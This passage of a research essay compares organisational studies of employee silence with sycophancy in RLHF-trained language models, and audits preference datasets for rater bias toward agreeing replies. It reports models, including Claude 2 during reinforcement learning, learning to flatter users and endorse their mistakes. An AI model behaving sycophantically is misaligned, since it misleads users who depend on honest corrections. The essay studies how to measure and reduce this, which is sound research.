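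Much of this evidence has two further weaknesses. Silence is hard for others to observe, so researchers depend on what employees say about themselves. Surveys also measure the supposed causes of silence without changing them. Morrison, See and Pan's laboratory experiment is an exception among these studies.

### Possible counterparts in a trained model

A reward model could attach something like the label "troublemaker" to a type of reply. Suppose raters choose a polite correction over congratulations 60% of the time and a curt correction only 20% of the time, and the data contain equal numbers of each. A reward model that detected only whether a reply contradicts the user would learn that corrections win 40% of the time, and would score every correction about 0.41 below the congratulations, including the polite ones that raters preferred.

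Real reward models can detect tone, so the effect would probably be weaker, but bad corrections could still lower the scores of good ones without the developer noticing. Asking raters to compare a curt correction with a polite version of the same correction would help the reward model separate tone from disagreement.

The fear of damaging a relationship is harder to apply to AI models. The interviewees feared losing people they depended on for information and cooperation, whereas a model that answers a paid annotator once doesn't depend on that annotator afterward. The parallel would be closer if a developer rewarded replies that make users come back, because a correction that drove a user away would then lose reward even if it was right.

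Eight interviewees also mentioned staying silent to spare people's feelings. In RLHF, the rater may be the one sparing feelings, and the model can then learn to withhold corrections without itself having any concern for the user.

Futility has a simpler counterpart in AI training, which is a correction that earns no advantage over agreement. If raters can't tell whether savings at 5% double in ten years or in 14, they may choose between the two replies at random. If they do, and all agreeing replies get one score and all corrections another, the two scores will be equal. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, a model that agreed with 30% of mistaken users before training will then still agree with 30% afterwards, however strong the optimisation. To reduce that share, raters have to recognise the better answer and choose it.

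An employee might react quite differently to a boss who stops shouting than to one who starts acting on advice. The first change makes speaking up safer, and the second gives it more impact. Removing a penalty for corrections resembles the first, and adding a bonus resembles the second, but a Bradley-Terry reward model has only one scale for both, so removing a penalty of 0.2 has exactly the same effect as adding a bonus of 0.2.

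The distinction between voice and silence is useful for measuring a model's behaviour. Suppose that two assistants each correct 30 mistakes in a week. The first assistant's users made 40 mistakes, so it left 10 uncorrected, while the second's made 100, so it left 70. A developer who counted only corrections would think the two assistants equally candid. To measure what a model leaves unchallenged, a tester needs messages with known mistakes in them.

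A test of whether an AI system corrects users' mistakes would miss the kind of good ideas that employees in Detert and Edmondson's interviews kept to themselves. For example, a user who correctly calculates how long their savings will take to double might still benefit from a warning about inflation. If neither of the system's two draft replies mentions inflation, a rater who is asked only to pick the better draft has no way to reward such a warning.

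Of the reasons for silence, employees' unspoken rules most closely resemble a model's trained tendencies. Employees carry these rules from one setting to another and apply them without weighing the risk each time, and a model likewise carries its tendencies into conversations that no rater will judge. An open-door policy may at first change little for people who learned elsewhere to keep quiet, and an instruction inviting disagreement may have only a limited effect on a model that has learned to agree. Knoll and colleagues argue that new experience can revise employees' rules. Further training can also revise a model's tendencies.

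The rule about solid data also suggests that raters who reward only complete, confident corrections could teach a model to say nothing when it has good reason to doubt a claim but no better answer.

### Where the analogy fails

An employee who stays silent out of fear expects something bad to happen if they speak up, whereas RLHF can make a model agreeable without any fear or expectation.

The closest workplace process may be staff turnover. Knoll and colleagues point out that team members may hold similar beliefs partly because people who thought differently have left. A firm could fill with agreeable employees this way even if none of them had ever suppressed an objection.

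This limits the effect of reassurance. Psychological safety is a belief, so a manager may be able to strengthen it with a credible promise not to punish bad news. A developer can tell a model during training that it is free to disagree, and the model may at first write more corrections. But if raters keep preferring replies that agree, training will make the corrections rarer again.

A model also can't lose a promotion or gain confidence with seniority, so retaliation, which nine interviewees mentioned, and inexperience, which 13 mentioned, have no direct equivalent. Some of the interviewees' colleagues resigned, which a model can't do either.

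About a quarter of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed could speak openly only to certain people or about certain issues. In standard RLHF, a single reward model combines the choices of many raters. Suppose that six raters in ten choose corrections 60% of the time, and the other four choose them only 30% of the time. An employee could learn to be frank with the first group and careful with the second. The reward model learns only that corrections win 48% of comparisons overall, so it slightly favors agreement with everyone. At strength 10, a model that began by agreeing with 30% of mistaken users would come to agree with about 49%, even though most raters usually chose corrections.

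One advantage of averaging is that a single vindictive rater has much less influence over a model than a vindictive boss has over a team. But in an office where most people keep quiet, one unusually bold employee may still speak up, whereas if a developer gives every user the same model, the model's tendency to overlook a particular mistake will affect everyone who makes it.

Despite these differences, the pattern of consequences shapes both what an employee says and what a model writes. Researchers can test this more directly with models by changing the rewards, as Ma and colleagues did, whereas organisational researchers mostly rely on what people report about their jobs. The relevant consequences for an employee include everything they have seen happen to colleagues, but for a model trained on preference data they are only which replies were preferred. A workplace remedy can therefore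 help in training only if it changes which replies are preferred.

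## Studies of how leaders invite and judge dissent

Managers affect how much employees disagree by what they do beforehand, such as asking for objections, and by how they treat people who object. In RLHF, these jobs usually fall to different people. The developer invites disagreement through the examples and instructions it gives the model, and raters judge the replies. Research on inviting dissent is therefore most useful for getting a model to write a correction, and research on judging dissent is most useful for predicting whether raters will prefer that correction. None of this research involved AI models, so any lesson for raters is a hypothesis that a developer would have to test.

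### Managers who seem willing to listen

James Detert and Ethan Burris studied which leader behaviours are associated with employees speaking up to their managers in a chain of casual restaurants. Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, a summary of their 2007 paper, describes a survey of 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts and a ten-month study of 223 shift managers. The researchers compared open managers, who listen to suggestions and are willing to act on them, with transformational leaders, who inspire people with a vision and urge them to rethink old habits.

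In the survey, openness and transformational leadership were both associated with more speaking up. In the ten-month study, only openness predicted later voice once the researchers controlled for how much each shift manager spoke up at the start. They argue that openness signals more strongly that voice is welcome, whereas some transformational behaviour can feel confining as well as empowering. An employee might hesitate to question a vision that everyone is supposed to share.

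Leadership was only weakly related to voice, accounting for an additional 6% of the variation in the survey and 2% in the ten-month study. Detert and Burris suspected that leadership would matter more in jobs that are harder to leave, since unhappy restaurant staff can easily find similar work elsewhere. Both studies were correlational, so outspoken employees may have made their managers more open. In the survey, the same people also described both the manager and themselves.

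The summary contrasts managers who announce an open-door policy with those whose behaviour encourages employees to speak up. This fits the earlier point that inviting a model to disagree has little lasting effect unless raters also choose its corrections. The comparison with transformational leadership also suggests the hypothesis that asking specifically for objections should elicit more disagreement than asking generally for excellence.

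In the ten-month study, openness was more strongly associated with speaking up among shift managers whose bosses rated them as better performers. Something similar could happen with models, because an invitation to disagree helps only if the model recognises the user's error. A model that doesn't recognise it may challenge users who are right. A developer could check this by first asking the model questions without any user opinion, then testing the invitation separately on the questions it got right and the ones it got wrong.

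### Two field experiments

Leaders who want criticism usually ask for it. Coutifaris and Grant (2021), in *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, compared asking with a less common habit, telling the team about criticism the leader has already received. Among chief executives, both habits were correlated with higher psychological safety in the top management team, as rated by board members. To test for causation, the researchers ran a field experiment that randomly assigned leaders to seek criticism or to share criticism they had received. A year later, sharing had raised their teams' psychological safety, but seeking had not.

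Two years later, the researchers interviewed leaders and employees to find out why. Leaders who had asked for criticism tended to become defensive or do nothing about it, and the openness faded. Leaders who had shared criticism had publicly committed to continuing. Their employees opened up in return and gave criticism that was easier to act on.

Random assignment makes the effect on psychological safety fairly convincing, but the explanation for that effect depends on what participants recalled. The experiment measured how safe people felt rather than how often they disagreed.

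An instruction to reward honesty is like a leader asking for criticism. To imitate sharing, a developer could show raters real comparisons in which experienced colleagues first chose a flattering answer, then noticed the mistake and changed their minds. Raters who see these examples should choose warranted corrections more often than raters who only read the instruction, and the difference should last if the workplace result also applies to raters.

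Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe tested one-to-one meetings at Sandoz, then the generic-drugs division of Novartis. Their early account, *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (2022), describes a trial of over 1,000 teams. In *Managing Culture*, Fernández Castro (2025) reports that 684 randomised teams had enough earlier survey answers to be included. The main result covers the 544 of these teams that also had usable answers afterwards, with 4,349 employees.

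Managers in two of the three groups received emails over six weeks encouraging regular one-to-one meetings, with a one-page guide attached. One version of the guide told them to discuss each person's needs and aspirations, and the other told them to remove obstacles to the person's work. Managers in the control group heard only that the company was studying meeting habits.

The researchers measured psychological safety by asking employees how much they agreed, on a scale from 0 to 100, that they felt safe sharing feedback with colleagues and that their team valued different perspectives. The table gives the change relative to the control group.

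| Teams | Meetings about needs | Meetings about tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1.7 | +0.9 |
| Lowest third at the start | +4.9 | +1.0 |
| Middle third | +0.6 | +2.9 |
| Highest third | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Needs meetings raised the average by 1.7 points, or 14% of a standard deviation, from a starting level of about 83. The margin of error runs from about 0.2 to 3.3 points. Task meetings had a smaller average effect, which could be due to chance. The two estimates are too close to establish that one kind of meeting works better than the other.

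The breakdown by starting level was exploratory, and its results differ between versions of the analysis. In 2022, Castro and colleagues estimated that needs meetings raised the middle third by 2.4 points, four times the later estimate. Both versions show the large gain in the lowest third.

Neither kind of meeting changed how strongly employees agreed that they could speak their mind without fear of negative consequences. That statement came from a separate survey about the whole company, so people may have felt safer within their own team without the survey showing it. But of the three statements, it is the closest to upward voice, and the trial did not count the objections people raised.

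It is also unclear which part of the needs treatment worked. Calendar data from 144 teams show that managers in the needs group held about 28% more one-to-one meetings, while the tasks group showed no clear change. But employees in the tasks group reported the clearer change in what they discussed, so extra time with the manager may have mattered more than the topic. Employees in the needs group also rated their managers better in general, so part of the rise in psychological safety may reflect goodwill toward the manager.

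This research may apply directly to paid raters, who have supervisors, although a model would not benefit from monthly meetings with its developer. A rater who notices that the instructions reward flattery may keep quiet for the same reasons as any other employee. A developer could randomly assign some rating teams to regular one-to-one meetings about what makes the work difficult, then compare how often teams with and without the meetings report faulty instructions and choose warranted corrections. The Sandoz trial suggests that the effect would be small and concentrated in the teams that feel least safe.

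Speaking up more doesn't always help an organisation. Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013), in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, studied 801 employees in 93 units of nine North American credit unions. Units performed better when more people spoke up to the unit's leader, who could act on the problem. They performed worse when employees mostly raised problems with coworkers who had little power to change anything. The researchers measured performance after employees had spoken up, but the study was correlational, and people in a badly run unit may have more to complain about to each other.

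This suggests that raters should ask whether the user can act on a correction. Someone deciding when to retire needs to know that their savings will take 14 years to double, but someone who wants help translating a letter that contains the ten-year figure may need only a brief note. A protocol that rewards both corrections equally could teach a model to interrupt people over errors that hardly affect them.

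### How managers judge people who challenge them

A manager rating an employee who has just objected to a policy is in much the same position as a user choosing between a reply that agrees with them and one that doesn't. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Burris (2012) distinguished speaking up to change existing practice (challenging voice) from speaking up to defend it (supportive voice). Managers rated employees who challenged practice as worse performers than those who defended it, and were less willing to endorse their ideas.

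The Institute for Public Relations' *Topic: Upward Communication* summarises the three studies behind this finding. The first was correlational, with data from 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors, so it could not rule out that the challengers really were worse at their jobs. The second was an experiment in which 45 business students and professionals played a manager and read about an employee who spoke up in one way or the other. They judged the challenger less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer. The third, with 51 teams of students running an imaginary bookshop chain, again linked challenging voice to lower evaluations and less endorsement.

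Burris and colleagues (2022) note that one line of studies has found the reverse, linking speaking up to higher performance ratings, perhaps because supervisors reward employees for trying to help. The findings may conflict partly because some measures count supportive and challenging voice together. A developer who counted every substantive comment as candour could make the same mistake, since a model can offer plenty of suggestions without contradicting the user.

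In Burris's scenario experiment, an employee's objection affected judgements of their loyalty and performance as well as of the idea. A rater who finds a correction unpleasant may likewise judge the whole reply worse, and a single click on the preferred answer combines these reactions into one judgement. One remedy to test is to ask raters about accuracy and tone separately, and to use the accuracy answer when training the model on factual mistakes.

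Burris's findings are also a reason to test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that models become more sycophantic when users judge replies to their own claims. A developer could have users and paid annotators judge the same pairs of replies and compare how often each group prefers the reply that agrees with the user.

#### Insecure and overconfident managers

In *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014) asked why some managers seem to dislike input from employees. In a field study, managers who doubted their own ability to manage asked for less input, and their employees spoke up less. This was a correlation, but the researchers then ran an experiment that made some participants doubt themselves. Those participants sought less input, judged an employee who spoke up more harshly and were less willing to use the suggestion. The researchers attributed this to defensiveness.

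Greater confidence doesn't always lead managers to seek more feedback. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* describes research in which confident managers often sought even less feedback than insecure ones because they felt they didn't need more information. The effect reversed when they considered what someone else might see that they did not.

A user might therefore reject a correction because it is embarrassing or because they feel sure they are right. For an embarrassed user, a reply could make the error less personal by saying that people often underestimate how long savings take to double. For a confident user, the interface could ask what they might be missing before it shows the two replies. A developer should test both changes on users whose claims are correct, because a prompt that encourages self-doubt could persuade them to reward a false correction.

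#### Help as a buffer

Troy Smith and colleagues (2025) studied which employees leaders trust with more autonomy and responsibility. According to NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line*, they first surveyed 315 pairs of leaders and followers in China three times over six weeks. They then asked 528 American adults to imagine being a leader in a scenario, and randomly varied how the employee behaved. In both studies, leaders saw employees who challenged them as a threat and gave them less power, while they saw supportive employees as sharing their goals and gave them more. The agreement between a correlational survey and a randomised experiment strengthens the finding.

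Leaders felt threatened by employees who challenged them, except those who also gave them a lot of practical help, for instance with a heavy workload. Besides showing goodwill, such help may give leaders a reason to keep listening, because they rely on the person providing it.

A good relationship alone may not have the same effect. In a study of 214 employees and 55 leaders, described by the Mendoza School of Business, Hurst and Kelley found that leaders were not more receptive to challenging messages from employees with whom they had a strong relationship, though the researchers had expected them to be. The study was observational, and the two teams measured different things, but together the results suggest that practical help protects someone who challenges a leader better than closeness does.

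In the savings example, a bare correction tells the user that doubling takes 14 years. A more helpful version also calculates how much they would have to add each month to reach the target in 10 years. If offering help makes raters more accepting of disagreement, they should prefer the second version to a congratulatory reply more often than they prefer the first. To test this fairly, a developer would also need a congratulatory reply with equally useful advice. Otherwise, raters might choose the correction for the extra calculation, and their choices would teach the model little about disagreement.

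Smith and colleagues' scenarios varied how the employee spoke and how much the employee helped, but not whether the objection was right. Offering help might therefore also protect a model that challenges a true claim and then gives a detailed plan for a problem the user doesn't have.

### Irritation in the moment and credit later

Ratings may depend on when they are given. In *Is Silence Golden?*, Nelson and Proell (2018) studied audit teams, the accountants who check companies' books. In a survey of working teams, people who spoke up about possible problems got higher performance evaluations. That finding was correlational, and Nelson and Proell followed it with three experiments on how team leaders react.

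Audit team leaders were irritated when a subordinate raised an issue, especially one that could mean more work to make the audit effective. But when they later evaluated the subordinate's performance, they rewarded speaking up. They gave the most credit for issues that matched the team's priorities, whether those were thoroughness or efficiency.

Users often rate an AI reply as soon as they read it, when they are most likely to be irritated. A correction that forces someone to redo a retirement plan may get a worse rating than one that changes a single word, though it is far more valuable. A developer could randomly assign users to give their preference either immediately or the next day. If the audit findings also apply to AI replies, users who wait should prefer warranted corrections more often, particularly when the correction creates work.

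If ratings are delayed until users know how things turned out, the outcome can affect the ratings. Nelson and Proell found that leaders rewarded speaking up whatever the outcome, but that the outcome still affected their evaluations. Suppose users want to lock away their emergency savings for five years, and one in five will need the money early and pay a heavy penalty. A warning is reasonable for all of them, but if users prefer it only when they end up paying the penalty, it will be preferred in only 20% of comparisons.

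RLHF would make this much worse. If all warnings received one score and all reassuring replies another, a model that originally warned half of these users would warn 20% of them at strength 1 and about 0.1% at strength 5. Raters who give delayed ratings should therefore judge whether the warning was reasonable given what anyone could have known at the time.

### Direct, polite and credible

Employees often soften an objection into a question or a hint. CUHK Business School's *Say what you need to say* explains why researchers have had reason to expect this to help and also to fail. A direct challenge may make a manager feel threatened, but it is also easier to understand, and a manager who understands the issue may think about it for longer.

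In one experiment and two field studies, Lam, Lee and Sui (2019, *Say it as it is*) found that directness did more to win a manager's endorsement when the speaker was polite or credible. The experiment gives causal evidence, and the field studies show that the pattern also appears in real workplaces.

Subordinates may misjudge how leaders react to assertiveness. Proell, Zhou and Nelson (2021) found that senior auditors considered more follow-up work and gave staff higher ratings when staff raised issues assertively, but the staff preferred a more passive style and thought assertiveness risky.

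A model could develop a similar habit if a developer responded to complaints about bluntness by rewarding hints. "You may want to double-check that timeline" is polite, but a user could easily miss that the timeline is four years too short. "Nice plan, though at 5% it will take just over 14 years to double" is equally polite and much clearer. Comparing polite and blunt versions of both the hint and the plain statement would show whether raters object to bluntness or to directness. If the workplace results apply, the plain, polite version should do best, especially when it includes the calculation.

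Rewarding a model for appearing credible requires more caution than rewarding it for being polite. A calculation helps raters check a correction, but a job title or an impressive-looking source may persuade them without giving them anything to check. If such signs of authority raise the scores of true and false corrections equally, the model will learn to sound authoritative. A calculation should raise the scores of true corrections more than those of false ones, and developers can measure whether it does.

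### Genuine and assigned dissent

An organisation that hears too little disagreement can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against every proposal. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared this with real disagreement in an experiment. Groups that faced a person who actually held the minority view produced more and better solutions than groups that faced a devil's advocate. This was true for all three versions of the devil's advocate role they tested.

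Listeners have less reason to reconsider when they know the objector would have objected to anything. If an assistant challenges every plan, users will probably learn to ignore it, even when it has found a serious mistake. Raters who reward visible disagreement would produce this kind of assistant, as would a quota, such as a rule that every good reply must contain one criticism.

The finding has limits as a guide to AI because Nemeth and colleagues measured how a dissenter affected other people's thinking, not whether the dissenter was right. This result doesn't show that sincere dissenters are right more often than devil's advocates. It is also unclear what sincerity would mean for a language model.

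A separate experiment on rewarding good behaviour at work is more encouraging, though it concerns help rather than dissent. Fernández Castro reports that she and two colleagues randomly chose branches of a large Ugandan bank where the most supportive employees would be publicly recognised. Two months later, they invited staff throughout the bank to offer advice to struggling colleagues. Some staff learned that their participation would remain private, some that their peers would know about it, and some that top management would.

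When participation was private, the awards made almost no difference, with 44% of employees contributing in the award branches and 43% elsewhere. When peers would know who took part, the awards raised contributions by 15%, and when top management would know, by 30%. Employees seem to have been protecting their reputations, but the advice from the award branches was still slightly more original and more helpful. Rewarding a behaviour can therefore produce good work even when people do it partly to look good.

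The private condition suggests a check for AI models. Training might make a model disagree in conversations that resemble rating tasks but leave it agreeable elsewhere. A developer could look for this by placing the same mistaken claim in a typical test question and in the middle of a long, ordinary request, then comparing how often the model corrects it.

The earlier check for hidden knowledge, which asks the model the question without a user's opinion, can also reveal when a model disagrees just to disagree. This works whether or not a model can be sincere. For example, a model that answers 14 years when it sees no user opinion may tell a user who also says 14 that the true figure is 16. A rater who sees only the final reply may mistake this for an honest correction, so the developer has to compare the two answers before asking anyone to judge the reply.

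## Measurements of agreement in existing preference datasets

If raters tend to prefer agreement, that preference should appear in data that developers have already released. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to look for it. The study examined 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies.

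The researchers had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or more concise. One feature was how well a reply matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. They then fitted a regression to predict the rater's choice from these features, and it was correct on 71.3% of held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data was correct on about 72%, so the features seem to capture most of what such a model can learn from these choices.

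Other things being equal, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone predicted choices better in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. But the regression estimated a single effect for matching, whether or not the user's belief was correct. If a saver says their money will double in ten years, a reply that agrees counts as a match even if ten is wrong.

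Sharma and colleagues also used the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, to pick the best of up to 32 replies. This reward model was trained partly on these data. When it chose from more replies, the chosen reply was less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, it became more common for the assistant to repeat mistakes about poets and to slant feedback towards what the user liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed.

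The reward model selected consistently less sycophantic replies when a request for truthful answers was added to the conversations it scored. It could evidently distinguish sycophantic replies from truthful ones to some extent, but its ordinary scores didn't penalise sycophancy enough.

A final test used prompts built around 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a reply that agreed with the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by a related reward model, while the corrections were written by people and gave no detail. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing replies, though on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers making the same kind of comparison without internet access also usually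 chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

### Flattery without a false statement

Much agreement does not involve endorsing a checkable claim. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures "social sycophancy", defined as excessive protection of the user's self-image. Three of its measures apply to preference data: whether a reply validates the user's feelings, whether it avoids giving clear guidance, and whether it accepts the user's framing of the situation without question.

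The study labelled replies to 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets, plus 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. In the advice data, 38% of preferred replies validated the user emotionally, compared with 33% of rejected ones, and 58% of preferred replies were indirect, compared with 54% of rejected ones. In HH-RLHF, the figures were 5% and 4% for validation, and 47% and 41% for indirectness. All four differences were small but statistically significant.

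Accepting the user's framing made no significant difference in either set. Of the three measures, this one is closest to inappropriate agreement, because a reply that accepts a flawed premise leaves a mistake unchallenged. Raters seem to have rewarded a soft manner slightly more than acceptance of the user's premise. But Cheng and colleagues didn't record whether the users in these pairs deserved the validation they got, and some of it may have been appropriate, such as comforting someone who has had a bad week.

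### Grading the claim before the reply

Bhattacharjee and colleagues dealt with this by having a language model assess the user's claim before grading the reply. Given the message about savings doubling in ten years, the model would first label the claim invalid and explain why. It would also record how open the user seems to correction, and how much harm a mistaken endorsement or a mistaken challenge could do. It would then rate the reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge (0), through clarifying questions, neutrality and omission, to explicit validation (6). Combining the two assessments shows whether the reply agreed or pushed back inappropriately.

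The researchers checked the grader against human labels twice. First, three of them labelled 299 replies for inappropriate agreement, and the grader matched the majority on 275. In all 24 errors, the grader flagged replies that the majority had accepted. On 99 further items with labels agreed by experts, it matched on 92. Most of the seven errors in this second check confused neighbouring steps of the scale, such as implicit and explicit validation. These errors matter because the main measure depends on which of two replies is higher on the scale.

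They then sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and graded a total of 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors vote between two replies, usually from different models. For Community Alignment, Meta asked paid annotators in five countries to choose among four replies, and the researchers converted these comparisons into pairs.

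Their agreeability gap is how often the preferred reply is the more agreeing one, minus how often it is the less agreeing one:

| Dataset | More agreeing reply preferred | Tie | Less agreeing reply preferred | Gap (points) | More agreeing reply's share, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
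| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Here a tie means that the grader put both replies on the same step, not that the rater was undecided.

Two other language models regraded much of the data. The three graders gave the same verdict on which reply in a pair agreed more only 54 to 61% of the time. But with each grader, the gap was positive in all three datasets and smallest in Community Alignment, at 1.5 to 3.4 points. The overall pattern is therefore much more trustworthy than the grade of any one pair. If the graders' mistakes were random, the true gaps would be somewhat larger than the measured ones.

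These gaps include all the cases in which the user was right. The pairs most relevant to sycophancy are those in which exactly one reply agreed inappropriately, which make up 13 to 20% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. The table gives the share of these pairs in which the rater preferred the reply with the error, and the same share for pairs in which exactly one reply pushed back inappropriately. Both are calculated from the published figures.

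| Dataset | One reply agreed inappropriately | One reply pushed back inappropriately |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

Raters in all three datasets tended to reject replies that contradicted a user who was right, but not replies that endorsed or excused a mistake. A protocol built on data like these would already discourage contradiction for its own sake, but it would still need a penalty for endorsing or excusing mistakes.

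Training can amplify even these small majorities. In the earlier example of a model that agrees with 30% of mistaken users, optimisation at strength 5 would raise the rate to 54% with Chatbot Arena's 55%, to about 68% with HH-RLHF's 58%, and to only about 32% with Community Alignment's 50.4%. These estimates favour the theory because they convert raters' choices in these pairs directly into scores for agreement, although the preferred reply may have won because it was clearer or longer. The main grader was also stricter than the other two, flagging 42% of replies for inappropriate agreement in a sample where they flagged 31% and 32%, so some of the "errors" that raters preferred were probably acceptable.

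Bhattacharjee and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against the simple explanation that annotators like agreement and models learn to flatter. But they only audited the three datasets and didn't train a model on any of them.

### Where raters rewarded agreement

The gap varies a lot with the kind of claim:

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
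| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own self | too few | too few | −7.7 |

Much of the overall gap in HH-RLHF comes from claims that deserved agreement, which is only partly reassuring. If most savers in a dataset have done the sum correctly, raters will rightly prefer replies that agree with them, and a reward model that can't do the sum may just learn that agreement scores well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of this and suggest auditing and reweighting the data by type of claim before training.

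A preference for agreement is harder to excuse when the user makes an invalid moral claim. Moral claims here are users' judgements of other people and of what the users may do to them. In one of the paper's examples, a tenant whose landlord ignored black mould plans to wreck the landlord's ratings from several fake accounts. Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeing reply to invalid moral claims far more often than the less agreeing one. Annotators in HH-RLHF showed no such strong preference, and those in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeing reply.

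The gap also varied with how open the user seemed to correction. The grader rates openness as low when users are defensive, want validation or treat the matter as settled. For valid claims, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 21.8 points when openness was low and 13.4 when it was high. In the other two datasets, the gap was also larger when openness was low, by five or six points. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, the gap was −3.5, so voters slightly favoured the reply that agreed less. These differences may arise because people who ask for criticism differ from other users in other ways or ask about less personal things, but they are another reason to test the prompt suggested earlier for overconfident users.

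The stakes had no consistent effect. In Chatbot Arena, the gap grew from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes, so the preference for agreement was strongest where challenging the user mattered most. In HH-RLHF, the gap shrank from 12.5 to 2.9, and in Community Alignment it stayed below 2. The effect found in one of these datasets therefore can't be assumed to hold in the others.

### Why Community Alignment is different

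Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the feedback protocol explains part of the contrast. A visitor to Chatbot Arena may vote for the reply they personally like, while an annotator for Community Alignment may reflect more on the values involved. If so, developers could reduce sycophancy by changing how they ask for feedback. The suggestion deserves some caution, mainly because the datasets differ in many other ways, and partly because three of the researchers also helped to create Community Alignment.

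HH-RLHF had 115 annotators, while the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) had 3,603. These 3,603 annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They went through a training phase and attention tests, and they explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons. The first turn of each conversation had four replies. A model wrote three of them together under an instruction to represent diverse values, and the fourth was an ordinary reply from Llama, Meta's own model.

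Ties explain a little under half of the difference between the gaps in Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Nearly 70% of Community Alignment pairs were tied on agreeability, which shrinks any gap. If its untied pairs had split 59 to 41, as they did in Chatbot Arena, its gap would have been about 5.4 points, compared with 8.6 in Chatbot Arena. Its actual gap was 1.5 points.

The sets of replies are a more serious rival explanation. Zhang and colleagues wanted replies that differed in values, such as religious and secular ways of comforting someone who is grieving. Ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, produced replies so alike that fine-tuning could barely teach a model to favour one set of values over another. With deliberately varied replies, the retrained model beat the original in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons. That experiment used an AI judge instead of human raters,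 but human raters can also choose only among the replies they are shown. Four replies can represent four outlooks on retirement and still all repeat the mistaken ten-year figure, so that no rater can reward a correction.

Chatbot Arena's two replies usually come from different models, and a stronger model might win on quality while also happening to be warmer. Some of Chatbot Arena's 59% may therefore have little to do with raters preferring agreement. Community Alignment's replies probably vary less in quality, which leaves less room for this confound.

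The mix of prompts differs too. Users talk about themselves in 37% of the Community Alignment examples, compared with 13% in HH-RLHF and 10% in Chatbot Arena. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Community Alignment also has the smallest gap within each kind of claim in the table above. It doesn't always have the smallest gap when claims are sorted by validity and openness instead. For contested claims from moderately open users, its gap was 11.6 points, almost the same as in HH-RLHF and nearly twice that in Chatbot Arena. The categories are also broad, so an "invalid moral claim" from an anonymous visitor could be very unlike one from a trained annotator.

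Language doesn't seem to matter much. About two-thirds of Community Alignment is in languages other than English, but the gap was even smaller in the English part, at 0.7 points. American annotators, however, preferred the more agreeing reply by 10.1 points on invalid factual claims, against 3.4 on valid ones. That result comes from only 375 comparisons, with a margin of error of at least seven points, so it may be a fluke. If it isn't, Community Alignment's near-zero average hides the same bias on the claims where a correction is easiest to justify.

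This comparison seems to weaken one candidate explanation, Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that data are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the message also judges the reply. In Community Alignment, annotators wrote every message after the first turn themselves, yet the dataset has almost no gap. This suggests that authorship alone isn't enough to produce a strong preference for agreement. The conjecture could still be true, because people paid by the hour to write messages may not care much about being right in them.

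The protocol explanation is plausible but unproven, because the three datasets differ in their raters, replies, prompts and the wording of their instructions all at once, so the effects can't be separated. A direct test would randomly assign raters to judge the same reply pairs, including clear corrections of known mistakes, under each dataset's procedure. If the gap reappeared between procedures, developers could reduce it cheaply by changing the procedure. Otherwise, they would do better to spend their money on the replies.

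### Is the comparison itself to blame?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Quan Cheng, 2026) argues that asking raters which reply is better will always reward agreement. Raters weigh accuracy, tone, detail and other qualities, each of which affects how much the others matter, and then have to reduce their judgment to a single choice. That choice loses most of the information but still reflects agreement with the user, because agreement is simple and tends to go along with perceived quality. Since the fault lies in the question, more data can't fix it. The paper proposes asking raters what is wrong with a reply instead, because errors are separate and can be checked one at a time.

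The results from Community Alignment are hard to reconcile with the argument that a comparative format is bound to reward agreement. Its annotators made ordinary comparative choices, and where exactly one of two replies agreed inappropriately, they split almost evenly. In several categories they preferred the less agreeing reply. Shapira and colleagues' theory also allows for either direction.

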